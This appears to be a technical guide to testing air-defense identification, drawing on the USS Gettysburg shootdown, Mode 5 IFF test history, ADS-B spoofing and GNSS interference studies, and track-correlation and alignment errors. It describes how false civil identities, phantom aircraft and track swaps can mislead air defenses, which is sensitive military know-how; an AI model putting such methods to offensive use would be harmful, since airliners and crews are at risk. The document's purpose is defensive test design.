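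The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing on and off. Sailors on duty at the consoles described stale replies, Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display and "spiral tracks". They also described replies that the system failed to match with tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network on which ships share radar measurements. These symptoms were all on the ship's side and could have occurred even if the jets' transponders were answering correctly.

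Position reports over Link 16 should have filled the gap. The link had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and was down that evening from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organization RAND, who describes deficiencies in both the ship's IFF and its handling of those reports.

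Radar information was also poor in the minutes before the launch. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, a surveillance aircraft overhead, had problems too. The strike group was under real attack and shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told The War Zone for *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

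The watch changed as the jets returned. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the incoming sailors did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning, and that the Super Hornets appeared as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. On a night of cruise missile attacks, an aircraft descending toward a carrier without a friendly reply matched what they expected an attack to look like.

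A crew that knows its IFF has failed can disregard a missing reply. The Gettysburg's crew treated the missing reply as evidence about the aircraft, but it resulted from a fault in the ship's own IFF.

The two people in the first jet watched the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. Both survived. According to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025), the cruiser fired at a second jet 92 seconds later. That missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, or about 100 feet according to The Aviationist. The cruiser was preparing to fire at a third jet when someone on board yelled "abort". Air Force Times reports that someone had meanwhile radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

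#### Equipment or people

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to insufficient joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors challenging a doubtful decision) on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. It mentions no equipment fault. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also lists the IFF malfunction among the causes.

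The investigation, as quoted by The War Zone, lists the deficient IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances of the shootdown, but concludes that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given everything the captain could have known. Task & Purpose reported that investigators also found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The shouted "abort" gives this some support, since it came from someone on the same ship with the same faulty displays.

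The equipment faults probably helped leave the jets without a friendly label, and people then treated "unknown" as "hostile". A test can measure how much better the crew would have done if it had known about the faults.

Navy officials told reporters that the IFF defect extended beyond the Gettysburg. One said the problem, in how IFF worked with other equipment, existed "across the board" and that the Navy had worked to get the software fixed. Another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. That sum covers more than the IFF repair, because officials described several software faults found while more than 30 warships were in sustained combat.

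After the first launch on the Gettysburg, the second and third jets gave the crew two more chances to make the same mistake. Many tests end when the system engages a harmless aircraft, because the system has already failed. Testers should keep the run going for at least five minutes after a false engagement, with more friendly aircraft arriving and someone protesting on the radio, and time how long the crew takes to stop.

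### What tests of Mode 5 found

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had long worried about how Mode 5 equipment would work once installed in larger systems. The Army, Navy and Air Force each started a separate program to build it. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, from the mid-2000s, called for tests of whether the three services' equipment would work together and how it would behave when overloaded. A later DOT&E review, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, found no coherent plan for buying or testing the equipment and warned of a significant risk that some of it might be "ineffective in preventing fratricide".

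DOT&E's 2009 review reported that tests had shown false targets, track swapping and reliability below the required level. The first two faults would show a crew aircraft that don't exist and identities that move between aircraft. Test scenarios that vary only whether a transponder answers would miss both. The Navy ran a formal operational test of its shipboard interrogators and its transponders in October and November 2011, and engineers corrected the software of both afterward.

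In June 2013, the services and allied forces spent two weeks on the US East Coast testing Mode 5 equipment from many manufacturers together. Before the analysis was finished, DOT&E wrote that the event had helped to resolve its earlier concern about a lack of Mode 5 testing across many connected systems. Its later assessment, *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, reports that Army helicopters and a radar, Air Force fighters and Navy patrol aircraft worked together, but notes deficiencies when the interrogators were Patriot and Aegis, the systems involved in the 2003 and 2024 shootdowns.

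The details are classified, and no public evidence shows that the deficiencies on the Gettysburg were the same as those from 2013. Still, test results for a transponder or an interrogator alone evidently don't carry over to the combat system that uses it. Testers should repeat the fault tests on the complete system, and again after each software release.

### Choosing the rates

Reliable public figures for these faults are scarce. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the cruiser's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, but it takes the figure from an account it does not name, and it is unclear what counted as a breakdown. If the figure is accurate, breakdowns came every 2 hours and 11 minutes on average. If they also came at random, a two-hour run would have a 60% chance of including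 at least one.

Testers can measure the local rate of silent civil transponders by recording a radar that detects aircraft by their echoes and counting the tracks on airline routes that never answer an interrogation. The example sector has 1,440 flights a day. If none of them is silent, the true rate is probably below about 0.2%, because the upper limit when no silent flights are observed is about three divided by the number of flights. A month without a silent flight would push the limit below 0.01%.

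Until such a measurement exists, a tester can assume 1% for illustration:

1,440 flights a day × 0.01 = 14.4 silent flights a day

At that rate, one silent aircraft enters the sector every 100 minutes. Because each flight stays for about 15 minutes, the sector holds a silent aircraft only about 15% of the time. The table gives lower and higher rates for a two-hour run, in which 120 flights enter.

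| Share of flights silent | Silent flights a day | Chance that a two-hour run has none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 89% |
| 1% | 14 | 30% |
| 5% | 72 | 0.2% |

At a 1% rate, nearly a third of two-hour crewed runs would contain no silent aircraft, so the tester should place one deliberately and weight the results afterward to correct for its frequency, as with emergencies.

The effect of a failure rate depends on its unit as well as its value. A simulator setting of "1% failure" may mean that 1% of flights never reply, or that each interrogation has a 1% chance of going unanswered. If the battery interrogates an aircraft every five seconds, a 15-minute flight is interrogated 180 times. With a 1% failure rate per interrogation, 84% of flights would miss at least one reply, but almost none would be silent long enough for anyone to notice. A tester could therefore report a 1% failure rate without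 ever having tested a silent aircraft.

Friendly military aircraft need a separate fault rate, and scenarios should vary it widely, perhaps from 0 to 50%, because a modern force with the wrong cryptographic keys may have as much trouble with identification as Mode 4 users had in 2003.

### Scripting the faults

#### One fault at a time

As with the accident conditions, the tester runs the same traffic with and without each fault. If the system labels an airliner "neutral" without the fault and "hostile" with it, the fault caused the change, provided the system always gives the same output for the same data. If its output varies, or if a crew is involved, the tester needs many runs with the fault and many without it.

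Scenarios should vary when a fault starts as much as they vary the fault itself. A 40-second transponder silence may be harmless at 100 km but dangerous at 20 km, when the system is about to recommend a launch. A reasonable test set would include separate runs in which each fault starts before first detection, midway through the approach and just before the recommendation.

#### Pairs

The eight faults in the table make 28 pairs. If overlapping replies count as an air-defense fault, because the air defense's receiver has to sort them out, six pairs involve only aircraft faults, six involve only air-defense faults, and 16 combine one of each. A tester who introduces only aircraft faults will therefore run six of the 28 pairs. Testers can skip a few pointless pairs, such as a dead transponder with expired keys.

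Two faults together can cause a failure that neither causes alone. Suppose the engagement doctrine changes a track to "unknown" after 60 seconds without a reply. In one run, an airliner turns toward the battery and its wing blocks the antenna for 40 seconds. In another, the interrogator has a coverage gap in one direction, which the airliner takes 40 seconds to cross. The label doesn't change in either run. If both faults occur in the same run and the airliner enters the gap just as it finishes its turn, the silence lasts 80 seconds and the label changes. If the two silences coincide exactly, the total is only 40 seconds and the label stays the same, so testers should run each pair of faults both overlapping and back to back.

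#### Faults the crew doesn't know about

The Gettysburg case calls for separating the fault from the crew's knowledge of it. That takes four versions of the same run:

| | Crew told that IFF is unreliable | Crew told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| IFF faulty | Can the crew work around a known fault? | Does anyone notice, and how soon? |
| IFF working | Does a false warning make the crew miss threats? | Baseline |

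If crews hold fire when they know about the fault and fire when they don't, reporting faults promptly would prevent more errors than extra identification drills. If they fire in both cases, the cause is something else, perhaps the displays or a habit of treating "unknown" as "hostile". The version with a false warning checks that crews haven't learned to excuse every missing reply, which would be dangerous. It must include a real threat, such as a cruise missile that doesn't answer because it has no transponder.

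Another version tests the change of watch. One crew works with the fault for an hour, then hands over to a second crew, and the tester notes whether anyone mentions the fault. The first crew should include somebody who has found it, or there will be nothing to pass on.

The test director and a safety observer must always know which faults are active. Crews should also get runs with no fault, in no fixed order, so that they don't learn to expect one. The simulation should log four things for every interrogation: whether the aircraft replied, whether the receiver decoded the reply, which track the computer attached it to and what the display showed. If an airliner is labeled hostile, analysts can use these entries to find the first step that failed. The final label alone wouldn't show whether the transponder was dead or a good reply never reached the display.

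## Adding false civil identity data and satellite-navigation interference

A crew can notice the gap that a dead transponder leaves on the screen, but false civil data can be harder to spot because it can arrive complete, on time and in the right format. ADS-B broadcasts can mislead an air defense for two reasons. They carry no authentication, so one aircraft can broadcast another's identity. They also report the aircraft's own estimate of its position, which usually comes from GPS or another global navigation satellite system (GNSS). If the satellite signals are wrong, an airliner with a working transponder and an innocent crew will report the wrong position.

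EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes two kinds of deliberate interference. Jamming keeps receivers from locking onto the satellites, so the position degrades or disappears. Spoofing uses counterfeit satellite signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position or time.

An air-defense scenario needs four conditions, which look different to the defender:

| Condition | What ADS-B shows | What the radar shows | Right answer |
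|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner with false satellite navigation | A real flight in the wrong place | An aircraft somewhere else | One neutral aircraft, at the radar position |
| Nonexistent aircraft | A plausible flight | Nothing | No aircraft |
| Military aircraft or drone under a civil identity | A civil flight | An aircraft in the same place | Unknown, until other evidence settles it |
| Civil aircraft whose data vanish | Nothing after a certain moment | An aircraft continuing on its way | Neutral, if the radar track is unbroken |

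### A real airliner in the wrong place

Interference with satellite navigation has become common. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, reports 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The data come from equipment on the aircraft, so they don't depend on pilot reports. They don't cover spoofing, which IATA is still developing a way to measure.

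Estimates of how often false positions occur are much rougher. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), quoting Aviation Week, reports that EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The same article says the true number is believed to be 50 times higher, which would be 300,000. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) cites a report by six European states that found almost 123,000 flights affected by radio interference of all kinds. Because these estimates differ so much, testers should vary the rate.

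At IATA's 2025 rate, there would be about 82 GPS losses among the example sector's 1,440 daily flights. The tester should choose an area and a time period and corrupt the data of aircraft that fly through the area during that period, rather than scatter the losses at random over the day, because interference is concentrated in particular regions. Long-haul airlines report it on nearly every flight from Europe to the Middle East and Asia, while it is almost absent on other routes.

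In a realistic scenario, aircraft in the same area should react differently to interference, because the effect depends on the receiver model and how the manufacturer installed it, according to IATA. The effect should also outlast the exposure. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Thirty minutes is twice the average stay in the example sector, so an airliner can enter with a false position and cross the whole sector without recovering, even if nobody is interfering with signals there.

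The scenario may also have to change the aircraft's true flight path. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) lists uncoordinated climbs, sideways deviations and more requests to controllers for headings among the side effects of interference. IATA adds false "pull up" warnings from the terrain warning system. A battery might therefore see an airliner on approach climb sharply for no visible reason, just as its ADS-B position diverges from its radar position.

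Data that doesn't depend on satellite navigation should stay correct. An airliner affected by interference still answers Mode 3 and Mode C interrogations, and the altitude in its ordinary ADS-B position messages comes from air pressure. A scenario that corrupts all of this data at once makes the interference look like a general transponder failure.

ADS-B messages also carry an indicator of position quality. EASA looks for interference by counting aircraft whose indicator turns bad after being good for a long time. An aircraft's equipment may not detect spoofing, so some false positions in the test should carry a good quality value. EASA and EUROCONTROL describe a future ADS-B function that would let receivers report their interference status, but older aircraft will lack it for years.

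### An aircraft that does not exist

On the morning of 1 March 2025, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision warnings about an aircraft that neither they nor the controllers could find. The warnings came from TCAS, a system on airliners that interrogates nearby transponders and can issue instructions to climb or descend. Pilots must follow these instructions immediately, even if a controller has told them otherwise.

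*Unknown Target*, by Longo, Ratto and colleagues, reconstructs the three hours of alerts from radio recordings and 110 messages that the airliners' equipment broadcast. Eight aircraft reported orders to maneuver. The intruder's altitude was 2,300 feet in 106 of the messages and 2,500 feet in the other four, which all came from one aircraft and probably contained transmission errors. The median distance to the intruder was 370 meters. At least two flights had clearance for a visual approach, which requires good visibility, yet no pilot saw the intruder.

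The cause is disputed. A US House committee wrote in April 2025 that the Federal Aviation Administration had traced the interference to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service was using near the approach path. Longo and colleagues describe the events as consistent with a deliberate attack. Their evidence for a transmitter on the ground is fairly strong, because a real aircraft would have had to hold one altitude for three hours and keep pace with each airliner in turn without being seen. But the data provide little evidence of intent, and the committee's explanation does not involve an attacker.

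The phantom also caused real aircraft to change their flight paths. Pilots reported orders to descend, and three flights broke off their landings. If a scenario adds a false aircraft near an airliner and the false data include transponder replies, the airliner may have to react. A battery crew would then see a real aircraft dive or turn away from the airport in response to the false one.

These phantoms came from transponder replies. ADS-B can also produce them, and the receiving software affects what a crew sees. *A Limited Demonstration of ADS-B Security* (Burfeind, Bowman and colleagues, 2019) describes a US Air Force flight test in which public tracking sites received false tracks. One site, which also located aircraft by comparing arrival times at several receivers, showed the test jet's real position alongside the false ones. Another showed only the false tracks. In a formation of one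 real and seven false aircraft, the second site's map showed one aircraft flying east while the rest flew west, probably because its software was filling a gap in reception. These differences in how software processes the same messages are another reason to inject messages rather than finished tracks.

### A military aircraft under a borrowed identity

From August 2025, a large Chinese military drone repeatedly flew over the South China Sea while transmitting the identities of other aircraft. StratNews Global's *Beijing Tests Deception Tactics With Mystery Drone Flights* counts at least 23 flights and lists a Belarusian cargo plane and a British Typhoon fighter among the identities. DroneXL's *China’s Wing Loong 2 Is Spoofing Transponder Signals* (2026) adds a North Korean passenger plane. China has not explained the flights. Liu's *US spy planes posing as airliners ‘serious threat’ in South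 China Sea* reports that China had itself accused the US Air Force in 2020 of using false identities at least 100 times that year.

A false identity with a true position is the hardest of the four conditions to detect. Ying, Mazer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* that a radar check cannot expose such an aircraft, since it is physically there. Detection depends instead on whether the identity makes sense. According to Taipei Times (2026), the drone often flew geometric patterns over the same areas for hours, which a cargo plane has little reason to do. Once, the real Belarusian plane was in the air at the same time.

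An easy version of the scenario can include both clues, with the drone circling under the identity of an airliner that is also airborne elsewhere. A harder version can remove them by having the drone fly a normal route under an identity that nobody else is using.

A false identity can also be accidental, as with the mistyped codes among the transponder faults. In a separate case, a Chinese aircraft broadcast a Royal Air Force code, and UK Defence Journal considered a misconfigured transponder on a trial drone as one possible explanation.

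### A civil aircraft whose data vanish

IATA lists both lost and false ADS-B reports among the effects of satellite-navigation interference. Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 had lost satellite navigation before air-defense fire damaged it near Grozny in December 2024. An airliner that has lost satellite navigation still has a working transponder, which keeps replying to radar interrogations. A system that treats "no ADS-B" and "no transponder" as the same fault will discard the good evidence in those replies.

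The data can also be lost only in part. An aircraft normally sends its position about twice a second. If four out of five messages are lost, a position still arrives every two or three seconds, and a crew may not notice. If reception is already poor, the same loss could leave the track blank for half a minute. Scenarios should include complete silence and partial loss. They should also include data that return after a gap, because the returning aircraft may appear on the screen as a new one.

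### Altering recorded messages

Researchers in Besançon, France, create these conditions by editing recordings of real traffic. Cretin, Legeard and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing the Resilience of ATC systems against False Data Injection Attacks*, divide each alteration into four parts:

- the action, which is to create, modify or delete messages
- the scope, meaning which aircraft and what period
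- the new values
- the reaction expected from the system under test

One example test adds a nonexistent aircraft for five minutes, with a call sign that belongs to the French ambulance service and a speed of 102 knots (190 km/h). The system passes if it reports that the speed is too low and that the aircraft is fake. The first requirement would be harmful in air defense, because a real ambulance helicopter could easily fly at 190 km/h and a system built to pass this test would treat it as suspicious.

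A later paper, *Test Data Generation for False Data Injection Attack Testing* (Cretin, Vernotte and colleagues, 2020), describes programs for each type of alteration. One replaces a value such as the altitude, shifts it, adds random noise or makes it drift steadily. Others delete messages, send an aircraft along a new path, add an aircraft, split one aircraft into many, or insert a flight from another recording. When the path changes, the program recalculates speed, heading and climb rate to fit, but it keeps the original number of messages, so a longer path over the same period can require an impossible speed. Testers need to check for this, or the system may reject the flight because of a flaw in the test data.

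The group tried its data on a published detector, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal flights and raises an alarm when it reproduces one badly. The detector caught random noise, a substituted route, an altitude drift and a speed drift. It raised no alarm when four out of every five messages were missing, although its original developers had reported catching that. It also missed a new alteration, in which the group shifted most of an Oslo–Paris flight's path by 100 km. This shift smoothed the curve of the network's anomaly score, which the group thought a person looking at the graph could notice.

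Vernotte, Cretin and colleagues, in *A Domain Specific Language to Design False Data Injection Tests*, extend the method to a network of simulated sensors. Testers can alter the data for one, several or all sensors, so they can represent the physical cause of the false data. False satellite navigation signals change the message itself, so every ADS-B receiver gets the same wrong position while the radar gets the right one. A false transmitter low on the ground may reach only one receiver. Applying the same change to every sensor, including the radar, makes the test pointless because no cross-check can detect it.

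### Detectors and their synthetic attacks

Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, trained two neural-network detectors on ordinary flights from OpenSky, the volunteer receiver network, and then on altered ones. The better detector reached an F1 score of 98.9%, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Its score fell to 91.0% on a kind of attack absent from its training, in which an aircraft appeared to stand still.

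Every attack in the study was synthetic. In training, the researchers added 82 feet of altitude, 1.9 knots of speed or one degree of heading with each successive message. Each drift changed only one value, so a reported speed would gradually stop matching the reported positions. Spoofed satellite navigation can shift position, speed and heading together, and the values may still agree. The researchers also discarded flights with missing data, which probably removed many that had met real interference. They left out message deletion because they considered it easy to detect, although partial deletion had defeated the detector in Besançon.

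The score also depends on the mix of traffic. Only about a quarter of the samples in the final test were normal, with the rest split equally among the three drifts. The network wrongly flagged 1.2% of normal samples. If it classified each of the example sector's 1,440 daily flights once, it would raise about 17 false alarms a day. If one flight in 1,000 really had false data, only about one alarm in 13 would be correct. For the unfamiliar attack, the false-alarm rate was 3.6%, which would mean about 52 false alarms a day.

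The time the network needs is also a problem. It computes a result in 7.26 seconds, which the researchers compare with the 5 to 12 seconds between radar updates. But each result requires 50 updates, and the recordings have one every ten seconds. The network therefore needs more than eight minutes of flight before it can produce a result, longer than the Vincennes crew had between first detecting Iran Air 655 and firing.

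Ying and colleagues examined the radio signal itself. Their detector caught 99.34% of false messages with a false-alarm rate of 0.43%. They recorded the real messages outdoors and the false ones in a shielded test chamber, so the network may partly have learned to tell the two places apart. Such a detector also can't catch false positions caused by spoofed satellite navigation, because a real airliner sends them from its own transmitter.

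In 2020, Cretin and colleagues found no publicly reported attacks to learn from. Testers can now record real interference by placing receivers near an affected area and using a radar to supply the true positions. They should use their own receivers because OpenSky filters out suspicious messages. A detector that performs well on synthetic drifts should also be shown to work on these recordings before anyone relies on it in an air defense.

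### Cross-checks and the harmless aircraft that fail them

An air defense system can check ADS-B data against its own measurements, most simply by comparing the reported position with the radar position. The software has to compare positions for the same moment, since an airliner at 800 km/h covers 2.7 km in the 12 seconds between two sweeps of a slow radar. If the allowed difference between the positions is too small, the check would reject ordinary flights.

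The second check uses arrival times at several receivers. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond, so:

expected time difference = (distance to receiver B − distance to receiver A) ÷ speed of light

If an airliner reports a position 60 km from both receiver A and receiver B, its messages should reach them simultaneously. If they arrive at B 100 microseconds late, the sender is 30 km farther from B than from A, and the reported position is wrong. With at least four receivers, the software can calculate where the signal came from. Both methods need accurate clocks, and many receivers take their time from GPS. The interference that misleads the airliner could also disrupt these checks, so a scenario should include a receiver whose clock has drifted.

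A physical plausibility check uses only the aircraft's messages. If an airliner's reported position jumps 40 km in ten seconds, its apparent speed is 4,000 meters a second. EASA treats such impossible speeds as a possible sign of spoofing. An air-defense system that feeds the jump into its classifier could instead mistake the airliner for a ballistic missile, and testers should look for this error. A slow drift, like that of the altered Oslo–Paris flight, passes the check because no single step is impossible.

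| Check | What it can expose | What it misses | Harmless aircraft that may fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar position | False positions, nonexistent aircraft | Borrowed identities | Light aircraft hidden from the radar by a ridge |
| Arrival times | False positions, nonexistent aircraft | Borrowed identities | Any aircraft, if a receiver's clock is wrong |
| Physical plausibility | Sudden jumps | Slow drifts, borrowed identities | Airliner whose position jumps back when its receiver recovers |
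| Flight plans and duplicate identities | Many borrowed identities | A copy of an expected flight | Diverted airliner, or one with a mistyped code |

For each row, a scenario needs both the deception the check should catch and the harmless aircraft in the last column. Otherwise a developer can pass the test by making every check as strict as possible.

Vernotte and colleagues list further checks that EUROCONTROL has developed for air traffic control, including signal strength and the direction a message comes from. If receivers are too far apart to compare arrival times, the result is "Not Validated" rather than "Not Valid". An air-defense system needs the same distinction, because a check that nobody could carry out is not evidence against the aircraft.

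Collision alerts can help locate the source of a phantom aircraft. Longo and colleagues estimated the source's position by combining the distances and directions in airliners' alert messages, with a median error of 855 meters in simulations. For the Washington events, two encounters narrowed the source to an area of about 4.3 square kilometers. This method would take too long to inform a decision to fire, but a battery's headquarters could use it to recognize that false data are coming from one place.

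### Trusting and distrusting civil data

An air defense that trusts civil identity data can let through an attacker using a false civil identity, but one that stops trusting the data loses some of its best evidence for identifying airliners. The risk of misidentifying airliners is growing as more civil flights pass near wars, and *Drones, missiles, and jamming* (2026), from the UN aviation agency ICAO, calls for stronger protection of civil aircraft from military threats. IATA says military forces are the largest source of deliberate, disabling interference with civil aviation, so a battery's own side may be corrupting the position data of airliners overhead when it jams drones.

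Suppose the example sector holds its usual 15 civil aircraft, all with working transponders and correct flight plans. Interference gives eight of them false positions. A hostile drone is also inside, broadcasting the identity of a cargo plane that has no flight plan for that day. Three possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Civil aircraft labeled neutral | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Accept ADS-B identity and position | 7 of 15 | Neutral |
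| Ignore all civil data during interference | 0 of 15 | Unknown |
| Accept a civil identity only if the radar's interrogator locates the reply and a flight plan matches | 15 of 15 | Unknown |

The first rule lets the drone through and leaves without identities eight real aircraft whose ADS-B data appear somewhere else on the screen. The third rule works because the interrogator locates each reply without satellite navigation. The rule would still mislabel a light aircraft without a flight plan, and it would accept a drone that copied the identity of an expected flight.

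Comparing such rules requires four kinds of run: normal traffic, interference without an attacker, an attacker using a borrowed identity without interference, and both together. Interference without an attacker should get the most runs because it is far more common than interference with one. Test reports should give the false-hostile rate and the share of attackers missed separately for each kind of run. If the results were averaged, the quiet runs could mask the failures of a rule that ignores all civil data.

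Some pairs of test runs should give the software identical data about different aircraft. The aircraft transmitting the wrong identity is a harmless cargo plane with a badly configured transponder in one run and an attacking drone on the same path in the other. No software can tell them apart from the data, so the correct response in both runs is to label the aircraft "unknown" and then call it by radio, ask it to turn, or send a fighter to identify it visually.

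## Adding track-correlation, data-link, altitude and alignment errors

An air-defense system can mislabel an airliner even when every aircraft answers interrogation correctly and reports its true position. The computer attaches labels to tracks, and every few seconds it must decide which track each new radar report belongs to. If it gets this wrong, the airliner can lose its civil label or take on the label of a nearby object. Misaligned radars, altitudes measured on different scales and late messages from other units make this mistake more likely.

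### Matching reports to tracks

The computer handles each batch of radar reports in four steps:

1. It predicts where each track should be by now. An airliner that was flying at 800 km/h 12 seconds ago should be 2.7 km farther along its course.
2. It measures how far each report lies from each prediction, in multiples of the expected error.
3. It rules out any pairing whose distance exceeds a limit, called the gate.
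4. If several reports and tracks still compete, it chooses the set of pairings with the smallest total.

Engineers call the measure in step 2 the Mahalanobis distance. If the east-west and north-south errors are independent, its square is:

d² = (Δx ÷ σx)² + (Δy ÷ σy)²

Δx and Δy are the differences between the report and the prediction. σx and σy are the expected errors in those differences, which combine the radar's measurement error with the uncertainty of the prediction. The general form, d² = Δᵀ S⁻¹ Δ, uses an error matrix S so that it can include height and correlated errors. In two dimensions, a gate of d² = 9.21 admits 99% of the correct reports. With expected errors of 200 meters in each direction, that gate is a circle about 600 meters in radius.

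Suppose an airliner and an enemy cruise missile are both flying roughly east at 800 km/h, with the missile far below, and the radar doesn't measure height. At one sweep, the airliner is 500 meters north of a reference line and drifting south at 50 meters a second. The missile is 500 meters south of the line and drifting north at the same rate. The computer predicts that their paths will have crossed by the next sweep, 12 seconds later, with the airliner 100 meters south of the line and the missile 100 meters north. The airliner flies as predicted, but the missile turns and ends up 200 meters south. Both east-west predictions are exact, so only the north-south differences count:

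| d² | Report at 100 m south (the airliner) | Report at 200 m south (the missile) |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner's track, predicted 100 m south | 0 | 0.25 |
| Missile's track, predicted 100 m north | 1.00 | 2.25 |

All four values are well inside the gate. The correct pairing totals 2.25 and the swapped one 1.25, so the computer chooses the swapped one. The airliner is now labeled "hostile" and the missile "neutral", although the airliner did nothing unexpected. If the missile had finished less than 200 meters short of its predicted position, the labels would have stayed correct.

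A radar that measured height would immediately separate these two aircraft, so testers should include crossings at similar heights. They should also check what happens when the airliner next answers an interrogation. The reply comes from the airliner's position, where the track is now labeled "hostile", and some software may correct the label while other software keeps it.

Gates cause a different failure when the radar misses a sweep. An airliner that turned as sharply as the missile did would be 1.2 km from its predicted position after 24 seconds. That is six times the expected error, and outside the gate unless the computer has widened it to allow for the missed sweep. If the airliner is outside the gate, the computer starts a new track with a new number and no label, while the old track continues straight ahead with the civil label. The crew sees two aircraft instead of one until the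 old track expires.

Fairbairn (2006), in *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)*, a briefing by the head of a Pentagon program on shared tracks, lists "duals", "swaps" and "merges" as possible causes of fratricide. Track numbers add more ways to go wrong:

| Failure | Typical cause | Effect on a harmless aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate tracks | Two sensors place one aircraft too far apart | One copy is "neutral", the other "unknown" |
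| Merged tracks | Two aircraft fly too close together to separate | It disappears under the other's label |
| Swapped tracks | Paths cross, or nearly cross | It takes the other's label |
| Changed number | A track drops and returns, or units adopt a common number | Information stored under the old number is lost |
| Reused number | The computer gives the old number to another aircraft | A question about it brings an answer about the other aircraft |
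| Identity left behind | The label stays with an old track or position | It becomes "unknown", and a newcomer may become "neutral" |

A reused track number may have misled the Vincennes crew. Track merges often lead to swaps, because when the two aircraft separate, the computer has to choose which one keeps the original number. A scenario with a merge should therefore run until well after the aircraft separate.

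### Alignment errors

If a crew sets up a launcher or radar with the wrong idea of north, the display rotates the whole sky around it. An error of angle a displaces a target at range R by:

displacement = 2R sin(a ÷ 2)

The 107-degree error in the 2020 shootdown would shift the reported position of an airliner 10 km away by about 16 km. An error of one degree shifts the reported position of an airliner 100 km away by 1.7 km. That is nearly three times the radius of the 600-meter gate, so if a correctly aligned radar reports the same airliner, the software will show two aircraft. At that range, an error of 0.35 degrees is enough to cause a duplicate.

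A rotation error affects evidence that depends on position, such as air corridors, flight plans and other units' tracks, and each kind becomes misleading at a different angle. It doesn't affect the computer's estimate of when the airliner could arrive, because distance and speed stay the same. Suppose an airliner is 100 km out, on the center line of a corridor 37 km wide that leads straight to the launcher. It will appear outside the corridor only when the error reaches about 11 degrees. A tester who examines the launcher alone might conclude that it tolerates errors of up to 11 degrees, but a networked battery would start to show duplicate tracks at 0.35 degrees.

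At 100 km, an error of 0.1 degrees in the radar's elevation angle shifts the measured height by about 175 meters. An error of 0.2 degrees shifts it by about 350 meters, more than the 300 meters that often separate airliners vertically.

A constant error in elevation angle can make a level airliner appear to descend toward the battery, because the height error shrinks as the aircraft approaches. With a one-degree error, the airliner appears 1,750 meters too high at 100 km but only 350 meters too high at 20 km. At 800 km/h it covers those 80 km in six minutes, so the display shows it descending at about 230 meters a minute. One degree would be a very large error for a radar.

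### Transponder altitude and weather

A transponder measures the outside air pressure and reports the height at which a standard atmosphere would have that pressure. The standard assumes 1,013 hectopascals (hPa) and 15°C at sea level. Real weather differs from this, so the reported height differs from the true height.

Take a winter storm in which sea-level pressure is 980 hPa and the air is 20°C colder than standard at every height. An airliner's transponder reports 3,000 meters. The tester can find the true height in two steps:

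- In the standard atmosphere, the pressure is 980 hPa at about 280 meters. Sea level in the storm corresponds to that height, which leaves 3,000 − 280 = 2,720 meters.
- Cold air is denser, so a layer of it is thinner, in proportion to its absolute temperature. The average for this layer is 257.5 kelvins instead of 277.5, so the true height is 2,720 × 257.5 ÷ 277.5, or about 2,520 meters.

The transponder therefore overstates the airliner's height by about 480 meters. Every other transponder in the area has much the same error at that height, so the airliners stay safely separated from each other. The error matters when software compares transponder altitude with radar height and treats a mismatch as suspicious. With a tolerance of 500 meters, the airliner passes in the storm if the radar is accurate, and on a standard day if the radar reads 175 meters low. In the storm with that low-reading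 radar, the difference is 655 meters and the airliner fails.

Radio reports add another discrepancy. Pilots near an airport set their altimeters to the local pressure, but their transponders report altitude without that correction. In this storm, the altitude a pilot truthfully radios will be 280 meters (920 feet) lower than the one on an uncorrected military display. The people playing pilots need to use the local pressure too.

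### Data-link errors

Not every unit has a working data link. According to Government Executive, the Army acknowledged in a briefing after the 2003 friendly-fire incidents that some units lacked continuous access to the shared picture. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and that even that link was weak in some cases.

If the receiving computer treats a late position report as current, it places the friendly aircraft behind its real position. For a fighter flying at 250 meters a second, a five-second delay produces a 1.25 km error, and any delay over 2.4 seconds puts the report outside a 600-meter gate. The fighter's radar track then has no label, and a friendly symbol with no radar echo follows it across the screen. The computer could also assign the friendly label to an enemy aircraft trailing the fighter.

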